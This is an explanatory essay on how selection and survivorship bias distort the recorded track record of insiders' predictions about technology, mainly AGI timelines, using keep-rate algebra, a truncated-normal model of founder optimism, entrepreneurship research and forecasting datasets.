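# Selection and survivorship bias in the track record of insiders' technology predictions

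## What a reference class of past predictions is and how selection distorts it

People who build a technology often predict in public when it will arrive, and readers who cannot check the engineering tend to judge these predictions by how earlier builders' predictions turned out. In artificial intelligence, the predictions at issue are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Readers deciding whether to believe the AI company executives who make these predictions now look partly to the history of self-driving cars, fusion power and the first decades of AI research. How accurate past predictions appear depends a good deal on which ones people recorded and kept.

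People use the history of past predictions in two opposite ways. The first is to discount a new prediction on the grounds that builders always say five years. A news article, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025), made this argument. It collected statements from the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, all putting AGI or something like it within a handful of years, and remarked that a date a few years out is close enough to tantalise but distant enough for most people to forget the promise before it falls due. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, applied the same reasoning to one person. Marcus compared Musk's April 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025 with Musk's August 2026 prediction that AI would be able to do anything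 digital at a superhuman level at the end of 2027. Marcus considers the second prediction to be the first with a later date, and thinks reporters should look up Musk's record on timelines before they print the next one.

The other use of past predictions is to argue that a new one should be believed, because experts have always said "never" and been wrong. Quartz has a list of famous wrong predictions of this kind, including a physicist's argument, published in the year of the Wright brothers' flight, that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Pessimists Archive collects news clippings of old panics about new technology, and the investor Marc Andreessen has cited it as history that makes "the pattern vividly clear". Todd (2026) gives a quantitative version of the argument in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares eighteen months of AI progress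 with forecasts from various groups and finds nearly all of them too slow. More than 1,000 AI researchers who answered a survey in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's reckoning, anyone who heard "six months" from them and assumed six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

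Both arguments have the same form. Most past cases of a certain kind turned out a certain way, so another case of that kind probably will too. The argument for belief has an extra gap, since a sceptic's failure refutes "never" without supporting any particular year. But the first premise of both arguments depends on a list of past cases, and such lists are easy to make. Critics of the industry have also made wrong predictions. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reviews the forecasts of a widely cited AI sceptic who in November 2024 called Meta "kind of a dying company"; its revenue grew 22% the following year. Marcus's examples and Todd's come from overlapping years, and both sets can be accurate, because neither writer was counting how common such cases were among all predictions.

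### Insiders, classes and rates

An insider is a founder, executive or researcher who predicts the arrival of a technology that their own organisation is building. The head of an AI company who gives a date for AGI is an insider, unlike a newspaper columnist who gives the same date.

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the present one. For a carmaker's promise of a driverless car by next year, it might be every dated promise of a driverless car that carmakers made over the previous decade. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the class. If 30 of 40 such promises missed their stated date, the base rate of misses is 75%. The same promise also belongs to the class of all carmakers' promises and the class of all promises about AI, which have different base rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference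 class problem.

Selection bias is error that arises when inclusion in a sample depends on something related to what one is measuring. Someone who estimates how often trains run late by asking passengers who wrote in to complain will get too high a number. Survivorship bias is selection bias in which the cases that failed or vanished are missing from the sample. Scientific American's *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality* uses an example from the economist Gary Smith. For the business bestseller *Good to Great*, Jim Collins picked 11 companies from 1,435 because their shares had beaten the market over 40 years, then looked for what they had in common. Smith objects that Collins should have chosen from the companies listed at the beginning of the period, without looking at how they later performed. From 2001 to 2012, six of the 11 did worse than the market. Predictions can go missing in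 much the same way. If a start-up folds before anyone has written down its promised launch date, the record omits that failed prediction.

### Early forecasters and lopsided lists

If insiders' predicted dates for a technology turn out to be much too early on average, part of the reason may be who becomes an insider. According to *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research project AI Impacts, people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and AI researchers who think human-level systems are near are more likely to work on them. Their predicted dates will therefore be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts. In the MIRI dataset, a collection of public AI predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the median person working on AGI gave a date around two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside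 that subfield. AI Impacts treats that gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection, since the AGI researchers may also have known more.

The rest of the explanation may be which predictions get recorded. AI Impacts argues in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that people who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it, and publishers have more reason to print them, so recorded predictions can be earlier than the dates people generally expect. To estimate the size of this effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, in which people answer because they were asked. The survey medians were somewhat later, by less than a decade on what AI Impacts calls a very rough estimate.

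Selection of forecasters and selection of predictions are different errors, though people often confuse them. The first makes insiders' dates too early, while the second distorts the measurement of how early they were. Suppose a technology arrives in 2060, and the people building it had expected it in 2040 on average, but their published dates averaged 2034. A complete archive of their beliefs would show that they were 20 years early. The published dates make them look 26 years early, and the extra six years come from the way dates get into print.

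Which error matters depends on the question. AI Impacts points out that a collection of forecasts becomes biased when different groups contribute different numbers of them, not simply because people who enter a field are optimistic. In the MIRI dataset, the statements made since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. Averaging those 41 statements to estimate when AI will arrive skews the estimate toward the views of the groups that made the most statements. This uneven mix doesn't matter when the question is how well insiders predict, because that question is only about insiders and their optimism is part of the answer.

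An executive's predicted date in this morning's news has passed through the same publication filter as the dates executives gave the press ten years ago. A full set of those older published dates would therefore be a fair comparison for it, even though the set would misrepresent what executives privately thought. But the new date has no outcome yet, so it cannot have been selected by its outcome. If the older dates are remembered partly because they were wrong, they are a poor comparison for a new one, however carefully the compiler checked each quotation.

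### Keep rates

A little algebra gives the size of the distortion. Let m be the true miss rate: the share of all predictions in the class, remembered or forgotten, that missed. A keep rate is the probability that a prediction of a given kind ends up in the collection someone is using. Let a be the keep rate for misses and b the keep rate for hits. Misses then reach the list in proportion to m × a and hits in proportion to (1 − m) × b, so the expected miss rate on the list is

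ma / (ma + (1 − m)b)

Suppose 100 of 200 predictions missed, and a compiler records 90% of the misses but only 10% of the hits. The resulting list has 90 misses and 10 hits, so it is 90% wrong even though half of the 200 predictions were right. If only 40 of the 200 had missed, the same compiler would record 36 misses and 16 hits. That list would be 69% wrong, even though 80% of the predictions were right.

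The result depends on a and b only through their ratio. A compiler who catches nine in a thousand misses and one in a thousand hits gets the same percentages as the one above, from far fewer predictions. A list of 800 predictions with a ratio of nine is therefore as biased as a list of 80 with the same ratio. The table shows the miss rate a reader would see at several ratios.

| True miss rate | a/b = 1/3 | a/b = 1 | a/b = 3 | a/b = 9 |
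|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 57% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

The left-hand column shows what one might expect from a forecaster's own page of highlights. The numbers in the right-hand column are both too high and too close together. On a list of 30 predictions with a ratio of nine, forecasters who miss half the time would show about three hits and those who miss four times in five about one, a difference that luck could easily produce or erase.

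Misses can be recorded at a higher rate than hits even if nobody prefers to record misses. Suppose insiders make 50 predictions with near dates, of which 40 miss, and 50 with distant dates, of which 20 miss. A recorder who doesn't know the outcomes but finds near dates more newsworthy writes down 60% of the near ones and 20% of the distant ones. On average, the record then contains 28 misses and 12 hits, a miss rate of 70% when the true rate is 60%. The recorded rate is too high because the recorder favored near dates, and predictions with near dates missed more often.

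A reader who knows the ratio k = a/b can correct for this distortion. If r is the miss rate on the list, the true miss rate is r / (r + (1 − r)k). Equivalently, dividing the list's ratio of misses to hits by k gives the true ratio. For example, if the list has nine misses for every hit and k is nine, the true ratio is one to one.

The same division is useful when k is unknown, because it shows how lopsided the collecting must have been to overturn a conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what its makers call the loudest public predictions about AI. By mid-August 2026 they had settled five of twelve, with one hit and four misses. If loud misses and loud hits were equally likely to get in, the best estimate of the true miss rate is 80%. If misses were four times as likely to get in, it is 50%, and if nine times, 31%. The site gives no keep rates,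 and loudness could favour either kind. (Five cases would be too few to settle much even with a known ratio.)

Published lists almost never report the ratio, and on some of them it has no finite value. Patrick Grady's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, for example, includes open forecasts as well as failed ones, and its stated purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication". But under the rules in *Methodology & scope*, a prediction whose date has already passed qualifies only if events have falsified it or its maker has retracted it, so one that has already come true cannot be added. With b at zero, the miss rate among predictions added after their date is 100% for any m above zero, and no correction can recover m. Such a list is still good evidence that eminent people have been badly wrong, and it gives a rough minimum for how many times, but it doesn't show what share of their predictions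 were wrong.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) is in the same position with its 29 entries, one per person, though it describes its timeline as curated and not a census. *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly* (Cuth, 2026) includes some predictions that came true, so b is above zero, but a reader cannot tell by how much. Cuth nonetheless concludes that "everyone in tech does this", meaning that they underestimate how long a hard technology takes to ship at scale. That may well be true, but eighty-two predictions with an unknown k cannot establish it.

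To learn the ratio, somebody has to choose a body of text outside the list in advance, such as every interview an executive gave over five years, extract all the dated predictions, and check what share of the misses and what share of the hits the list contains. It is simpler to keep every prediction from the start, as the annual State of AI Report (2026) does. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which are left unchanged and all graded in the following edition. Of 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were partly right. Both keep rates are one, so the miss rate needs no correction for selection. It is 33%, or 52% if the partial cases count as misses. Keep rates may not explain the whole difference between those figures and the 80% on the AI Forecast Ledger, because the report grades its own predictions and covers things like acquisitions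 and benchmark scores a year ahead, which is a different task from dating AGI.

A builder's belief passes through several filters, in a fixed order, before it appears as a prediction on a list in somebody's argument. The first filter is who becomes an insider at all. The next three are which dates insiders state and others record, which of those dates people remember and quote, and whether a scorer counts each one as a hit, a miss or not yet due. The last is which technologies the person making the argument chooses to compare with AI.

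## Why founders and executives are more optimistic than the rest of their field

People seldom start a company to build something they expect to arrive after they retire. This alone is enough to make founders' predicted dates earlier than their colleagues', and a small model shows roughly how much earlier.

Suppose the researchers in a field each estimate how many years remain until a technology arrives. Their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that the technology really will arrive in 20 years, so the field is right on average, and that people found companies only if their own estimate is below 10 years. About 16% of the field qualifies. The mean of a bell curve cut off in this way is

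μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), with z = (c − μ) / σ

where μ is the field's mean, σ its standard deviation and c the cut-off. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve to the left of z. With a cut-off of 10 years, z is −1 and the fraction is 0.2420/0.1587, or 1.525. The founders' mean estimate is therefore 20 − 15.25 = 4.75 years, while everyone else's is 22.9.

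The founders are 15 years too early on average, yet nobody in the model is prone to wishful thinking. Everyone drew an estimate from the same distribution, centred on the truth, and the founders are the people whose errors happened to fall on the early side. (The bell curve also puts about 2% of estimates below zero, which makes no sense for a future arrival. Without those, the founders' mean is 6.2 years.)

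A strict cut-off exaggerates the effect, since some people found companies while expecting a long wait. Suppose instead that someone whose estimate is ten years shorter is only twice as likely to found a company. The founders' mean estimate is then about 13 years. But sorting can happen more than once, first when people choose AGI research and again when some of them start companies. If both steps have this effect, the mean falls to about six years, close to the result of the strict cut-off.

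### Entry without overconfidence

Economists have for decades studied a similar puzzle called excess entry, in which more people start businesses than the market can support and many of them fail. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, by Hogarth and Karelaia, shows mathematically that these failures can occur without overconfidence, which is the usual explanation for them.

In their model, each potential entrepreneur has a true level of skill and an imperfect estimate of it. A business succeeds only if the owner's skill is above some threshold. People who wrongly believe they are above the threshold start businesses that fail, but those who wrongly believe they are below it never start one, so their mistakes go unseen. Any imperfection in self-knowledge therefore produces visible failures, even if people's estimates are right on average.

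Hogarth and Karelaia then simulated populations of 100 potential entrepreneurs, 50,000 times for each setting. In a tough market, where only the most skilled 16% could succeed, 8% of entrants failed even when estimated and true skill correlated at 0.9. They also simulated populations that underrated themselves by 0.9 standard deviations on average, with a correlation of 0.5. Of those who entered anyway, 22% failed in the tough market and 15% failed in an easy market, where 69% of the population had enough skill. The entrants to the easy market had underestimated their skill on average.

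Surveys of entrepreneurs are hard to interpret because, as Hogarth and Karelaia point out, they leave out everyone who considered starting a business and decided against it. In a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, while only 39% thought a business like theirs had such a good chance. Active entrepreneurs in tough markets will nearly always look overconfident, even if the population they came from was not overconfident.

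Selection need not make founders' stated beliefs wrong if they discount their first impressions of their own skill. If estimated and true skill have a correlation of 0.5, someone whose estimate is two standard deviations above average should expect their true skill to be only one above. The entrepreneurs in the model apply this discount when they decide whether to enter, so their decisions are reasonable bets. But Hogarth and Karelaia measure overestimation by comparing true skill with the undiscounted estimate. Entrepreneurs who announced the discounted estimate would be right on average, though many would still fail.

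The same applies to dates. A researcher who estimates five years, in a field whose average estimate is 20, can publish that estimate or can ask why so many competent colleagues disagree and move some way toward their view. The founders in the cut-off model publish their original estimates. If real founders adjusted theirs, selection would still determine who starts companies, but it would bias their predictions much less.

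### Optimism before the business starts

Founders may become optimistic only after starting a company, because running one encourages optimism. To test this, a researcher needs to know what people believed while they were still employees. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, in *Entrepreneurship* (2014), used 18 annual rounds of a British survey that followed about 5,000 households from 1991. Each year, interviewers asked people whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same financially in a year's time, and whether they were better or worse off than a year earlier. The researchers could then compare each person's forecast with what that person reported a year later.

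Employees who later became self-employed were too optimistic even before they switched. Among people with the same characteristics and likely outcomes, Dawson and colleagues found that these employees were about 10% more likely to forecast an improvement than employees who never switched. Once they were established in self-employment, the difference was about 38%. Optimists therefore seem to be drawn to self-employment, which then seems to make them more optimistic.

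An alternative explanation is what the researchers call rational learning. If half of workers turn out to earn 100 and half 50, and nobody knows in advance which half they are in, everyone should expect to earn 75. Those who turn out to earn 50 then leave for self-employment, where they can expect 60. All the leavers forecast too high, even though their forecasts were sensible. If rational learning were the full explanation, the future self-employed would have had disappointing results but the same expectations as other employees. In the British data, their expectations were higher too. Employees who said they would like to start a business were also more optimistic than those who would not, and rational learning can't explain that, because they expressed the wish before the outcome of the forecast was known.

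A later paper by the same team, *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019), examined whether the optimists' confidence in themselves was justified. It compared 618 people who later became self-employed business owners with 7,367 who stayed employees. It measured optimism in the early years of the data and earnings in later years, so that a single unlucky year could not affect both. Business owners with below-average optimism went on to earn 32% more than those with above-average optimism, after allowing for what each had earned as an employee. Among people who stayed employees, the optimists earned slightly more.

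That result is some evidence against the idea that optimism reflects private knowledge. If hopeful employees had expected to do well because they could see good opportunities, they should have earned more once they started businesses. They earned less, as one would expect if optimism leads people to start businesses that more cautious people would not.

The sorting was fairly weak, however. An increase of one standard deviation in optimism raised the chance of becoming self-employed by about 21%. If founding an AI company depended no more strongly than that on a researcher's estimated date for AGI, the founders' estimates in the model above would be about two years earlier than their field's, rather than 15. But these studies used a noisy measure of general optimism about one's finances, and many of the businesses were small practices and shops. A belief about when AGI will arrive is much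 more closely related to the decision to found an AGI company, so the sorting there is probably stronger, though the British data can't be used to estimate by how much.

Laboratory evidence is weaker. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) gave each participant $10 and let them choose whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight entrants. The top-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and the other entrants lost their $10. Some rounds ranked people at random, and others ranked them by skill at puzzles or trivia. More people entered when skill counted, and entry was highest in sessions for which people had volunteered knowing that it would. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect", because people who were confident enough to volunteer overlooked that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Founders who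 feel exceptional compared with most researchers may likewise overlook that they are competing with other founders.

Six of the eight original sessions contained only men. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women. This time, people who had volunteered for a contest of skill entered less often than those who hadn't, mainly because of the women. The women who volunteered also scored worse than the men on the quiz about sport and current events, so staying out was sensible. In a second experiment, with an addition task that men and women did equally well, self-selection had no effect. The original finding may still hold for men or for certain tasks, but it doesn't hold for volunteers in general. Hogarth and Karelaia separately object that in a small market, a person with some idea of their skill has more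 reason to enter than a person facing a lottery, so extra entry in the skill rounds doesn't establish overconfidence.

### The gap between AI insiders and other experts

In the MIRI dataset, AGI researchers expected AI sooner than other AI researchers did, as one would expect from selection. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) puts the difference between the medians at 18 years and says about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. The grouping is rough because a colleague had sorted people quickly, probably already knowing some of their predictions.

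Grace considers three explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do. They may know something from their work that others have yet to learn. Or the optimists among AI researchers may have moved into AGI. Grace finds it hard to imagine that selection explains none of the gap, and tried to tell the explanations apart by the shape of the data. If AGI researchers underestimated their own projects, their estimates might look like everyone else's with the waiting times halved. Selection would make their estimates resemble the early end of the other group's range, and expertise might produce a narrower band of dates. But all three would give similar curves, and all roughly fitted the data. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish them either, because the cut-off model, which includes neither expertise nor bad planning, happens to put founders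 18 years ahead of everyone else.

Those predictions are now old. The most systematic recent comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has surveyed a panel of AI experts every month since June 2025. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and 76 people from industry. In the first three rounds, people from industry made much the same forecasts as the other experts. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question about the speed of AI progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

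The heads of the AI companies gave much earlier dates than the panel. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said five to ten years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the dates the panel gave in April and May 2026. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

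This gap also appears to be about two decades, but the executives and the panel answered different questions. The panel was asked when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. Its definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Executives tend to use looser definitions, which makes their dates earlier. But the panel's 2050 date assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20% would push the panel's date later and widen the gap.

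Industry staff didn't predict earlier dates than the professors, which they should have done if joining the industry were the main filter. The filtering may instead happen among those who found companies or rise to lead them. Executives also have reasons to name early dates in public that don't apply to an employee filling in a survey. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, so a difference between the leading laboratories and everyone else might not show in the results.

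*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found signs of such a difference in optimism in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers mentioned selection themselves, saying that "deep believers" often join from academia.

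Companies attract optimists, and universities also discourage them. One professor told Field and colleagues that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risked ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". So academics are a selected group too, and their average view isn't a neutral measure of what a well-informed person would think. The interviewees aren't a neutral sample either, because the researchers invited 182 people and 25 agreed, some of them recommended by earlier participants. The interviews can show how this sorting might work, but 25 people are too few to measure how strong it is.

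### Do insiders simply know more?

One objection to this explanation is that people at AI companies have seen things outsiders haven't. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that staff remember what the systems were like two and four years earlier, and remember people raising objections at the time that turned out to be false. This experience is evidence about the speed of progress, and outsiders get it late or not at all.

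So far, the insiders' forecasts have held up better than the panel's. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. AI did so in September 2026. The panel also expected progress to be too slow over shorter periods. In spring 2026 the median expert forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

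Insiders' early predictions may have proved accurate because insiders had better information, or because they were optimists by temperament during a period of fast progress, when anyone who predicts early dates does well. Better information should also lead insiders to predict later dates than outsiders on some questions, because they can see that some problems are harder than they look, so a group that predicts earlier dates on everything is harder to credit with special knowledge.

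A belief recorded before someone had access to a laboratory's secrets gives a cleaner test. The best-known case is Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and is often said to have predicted in 2009 that AGI would arrive by 2028. He published the prediction in a blog post in the last days of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), while he was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute in London. In the post, Legg gave 2025, rather than 2028, as the single most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. The average of his probability distribution was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also said that 2025 had been his prediction for the previous ten years. A blogger, Al Fin (2009), copied the same figures that December in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, so Legg did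 not adjust them later.

Legg's forecast has hardly changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds of an AI agent by 2028 that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, with the full range of human cognition following three to six years later. He held this belief a decade before DeepMind existed, so neither running the laboratory nor anything he saw there can have caused it.

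Legg did have expertise by then, and his post explains his reasoning. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, so he thought the remaining obstacle would be finding the right algorithms rather than computing power. Neuroscience had persuaded him that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and he took this as a hint about how to design an AGI. But others with comparable knowledge disagreed. In the comments, Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the future of AI, objected that such a narrow range required an explanation of why other experts disagreed. He named the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI. The few people he knew who combined theoretical neuroscience with an interest in AGI had given him roughly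 similar estimates, but he acknowledged "quite likely a selection bias" both in whom he asked and in who chooses to study those subjects.

Shulman objected that you should be less confident when equally competent people disagree with you, a point the founders in the cut-off model ignore. Legg answered that the others were looking at the wrong evidence, and he may turn out to be right. His case is good evidence that expecting AGI early can come before founding a company and lead people to start one. But it is a single case, and people looked up his old blog because DeepMind succeeded. A proper test would also need the 2009 forecasts of researchers who expected AGI by 2025 and founded nothing, and of founders who once expected it in 2070, but nobody has collected them.

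### Who stays and who rises

Selection continues after a company starts. Hogarth and Karelaia cite one estimate that 75% of new businesses last no more than five years, and another that about half close within four years and that owners regard two-thirds of those closures as unsuccessful. After a company closes, reporters have little reason to ask its founder when the technology will arrive.

Hogarth and Karelaia's simulations suggest that failure removes the more overconfident entrants. In the tough market with a correlation of 0.9, entrants who failed had overestimated their skill by 0.9 standard deviations, and those who succeeded by only 0.1. If founders who expect a technology too soon tend to run out of money before it arrives, the executives who remain are less optimistic as a group than the founders who started alongside them. A collection of past predictions drawn from companies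 that still exist would then make founders look better at predicting than they were. The link between early predictions and closure is weaker for an AI company that can live on sales of existing products, or on new investment, after its predicted date passes.

Staff departures can shorten a laboratory's average forecast even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 staff expect AGI in ten years on average. If the 20 with the longest estimates, averaging 20 years, lose interest and leave, the average among the rest falls to 7.5 years. To outsiders, it would look as if the staff had learned something. Field and colleagues found that current company researchers mostly thought the path clear, while the four former ones they interviewed had mixed views. This could be because the doubters had left or because people become more doubtful once they are away from believing colleagues, but four interviews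 are too few to tell.

Promotion may add to the effect. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, built a mathematical model in which a board chooses its next chief executive by looking at managers' results. Overconfident managers underestimate risk and therefore take more of it, so their results are more often among the very best and the very worst. For example, suppose bold and cautious managers get the same results on average, but the bold managers' results have twice the spread. Then 15.9% of bold managers reach a level that only 2.3% of cautious managers reach. A board that promotes managers for reaching that level will pick a given bold manager about seven times as often as a given cautious one, even though they are equally able. The model is theoretical and concerns confidence about business risks rather than dates for AGI, but a manager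 who bets heavily on a technology arriving early is taking this kind of risk.

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) found, both in laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, that people who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes had worse records overall. Forecasters who often make extreme predictions will sometimes be right about an extreme event, while careful forecasters, who stay near the average, will miss it. Suppose that 2 of 20 technologies arrive within five years. Someone who predicted that all 20 would arrive is right about those 2 and wrong about the other 18, while someone who predicted that none would is right about 18 but misses the 2 that did.

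Several leaders of AI companies made their names by betting that neural networks would keep improving as they grew, which most of their field thought unlikely. Being right counts in their favour, but how much depends on how many other unlikely things they were predicting at the time. Legg does fairly well by this standard, since he had kept to one date for ten years instead of announcing a new one every year. But this also means that his record on the arrival of AGI is a single prediction, with a 90% range that runs to 2036.

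## Which predictions are stated in public and recorded

Researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to predict it publicly than equally confident researchers who expect it much later. Someone who expects AGI in five years has good reason to tell people, while someone who expects it in sixty may go a whole career without having occasion to mention it. AI Impacts gives several reasons for this difference.

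People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. A web search finds more pages for "homeopathy works" than for "homeopathy doesn't work", and AI Impacts doubts that this reflects what most people believe. Authors who write about the future want to surprise their readers, which an ordinary date doesn't do. This should favour very late dates as well as very early ones, but people who expect a technology to arrive very late often don't give a year. For example, a critic may write that AGI is nowhere in sight, which is a striking claim but contains no date to record.

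Worry has a similar effect, since people who expect human-level AI within a decade tend to be more worried about it than people who expect it in a century.

Whether people mention AI also depends on the period they are discussing. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it is part of the world they are describing. The other five will describe a 2050 without it and probably won't mention it. If each date falls in the middle of its decade, the ten writers expect AI in 2050 on average, but the dates in their books average 2025. None of them exaggerated, and even a careful compiler couldn't correct the average, because the other five never wrote their dates down.

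Something like this may have happened in the early decades of AI research. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that the vast majority of early publications contain nothing about how soon human-level machines would arrive. He suggests that most early researchers may have been more sceptical than famous optimists such as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, but less motivated to write about it.

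A 1972 survey gives this some support. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. By contrast, all six public predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the MIRI collection, were for less than 30 years ahead. Even if everyone who answered 20 to 50 years had expected less than 30, the chance that six randomly picked respondents would all expect less than 30 years would be only about 4%. The comparison is loose, though, because most of the six predictions came before 1971, and researchers' early confidence was fading by the time of the survey.

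### Predictions that something will not happen

Some sceptical statements go unrecorded even though they include a date. People who compile forecasts can easily overlook a reverse prediction, which states that something will not have happened by a given date. For example, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would have passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. AI Impacts found that the MIRI collection treated the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor, although both men had committed themselves to the same year.

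Leaving out people like Kapor, who bet against a technology's arrival, can make forecasters as a group look worse than they are. Suppose ten pairs of people each bet on whether a different technology will arrive by a certain date, and three of the technologies arrive in time. The full record has 20 predictions and 10 misses, since one person in each pair is wrong. A record of only the people who bet on arrival has 10 predictions and 7 misses, so the miss rate rises from 50% to 70%. An executive's record also loses hits if the person compiling it skips interviews in which the executive correctly said that a technology was more than five years off.

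The same omission can produce dates that nobody chose. The MIRI collection once included several predictions of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers entered the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two. If the question had been about 100 years, the same people would have seemed to predict 100.

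The edited version of the collection therefore allows up to two dates for each prediction: the earliest year by which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which the speaker implied that it was less likely than not. A prediction of "about 2045" gets 2045 for both dates. A prediction that AI will not exist in 2050 gets 2050 for the second date and a blank for the first.

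AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries that seemed too biased to correct, and added a few missing predictions, reducing the collection from 95 entries to 65. The medians of the two dates are 2037 and 2033. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who first analysed the collection, had assigned each prediction a single date, with a median of 2030. Their method still gives a median of 2030 after these changes, so the later medians come from reading the statements differently.

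### What executives gain and risk by naming a date

The heads of AI companies have further reasons to name a date or keep quiet. An early date may help them raise money, since investors will presumably pay more for a share of a company that is three years from AGI than for one that is thirty years away. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Playing Favorites*, Lou, Cohen and Malloy studied the conference calls on which executives take questions from stock analysts. Companies that called disproportionately on analysts who already favoured them tended to do worse afterwards and had more disappointing earnings, which suggests that their executives were steering the conversation away from bad news. They found this selective calling was more common when companies were about to issue shares or executives were about to sell their own. A company raising money could similarly put the researchers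 who are most optimistic about AGI in front of reporters, without anyone having to say something they didn't believe.

Predicting an early date for AGI may also attract staff, since researchers who believe AGI is near might prefer an employer who agrees. This gives executives a plausible motive, but it doesn't show that any of them has made a predicted date earlier to attract recruits.

Fear of lawsuits should work in the opposite direction, because it gives executives a reason to predict a vague date or none at all. *Security Analyst Independence* (2004), a study from the Research Foundation of CFA Institute, reports that US securities laws hold managers liable for forecasts they supply, and that the company statements that prompt shareholder lawsuits are almost always optimistic. According to the study, this risk should also lead managers to restrain over-optimistic analysts. The study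 found that analysts' optimism became less closely tied to their employers' banking and trading business between 1980 and 1996, but lawsuits may not have been the cause.

The stock market also provides the best measurements of selective silence. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, studied 523 analysts who together covered 3,774 companies. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), the analysts tended to start covering a company when they had favourable information about it and to stop when the information was unfavourable, so the bad news rarely appeared in their last report. Newly added companies earned a higher return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) than companies the analysts already covered. Dropped companies earned a lower return than those already covered, and companies that none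 of the analysts covered earned the lowest.

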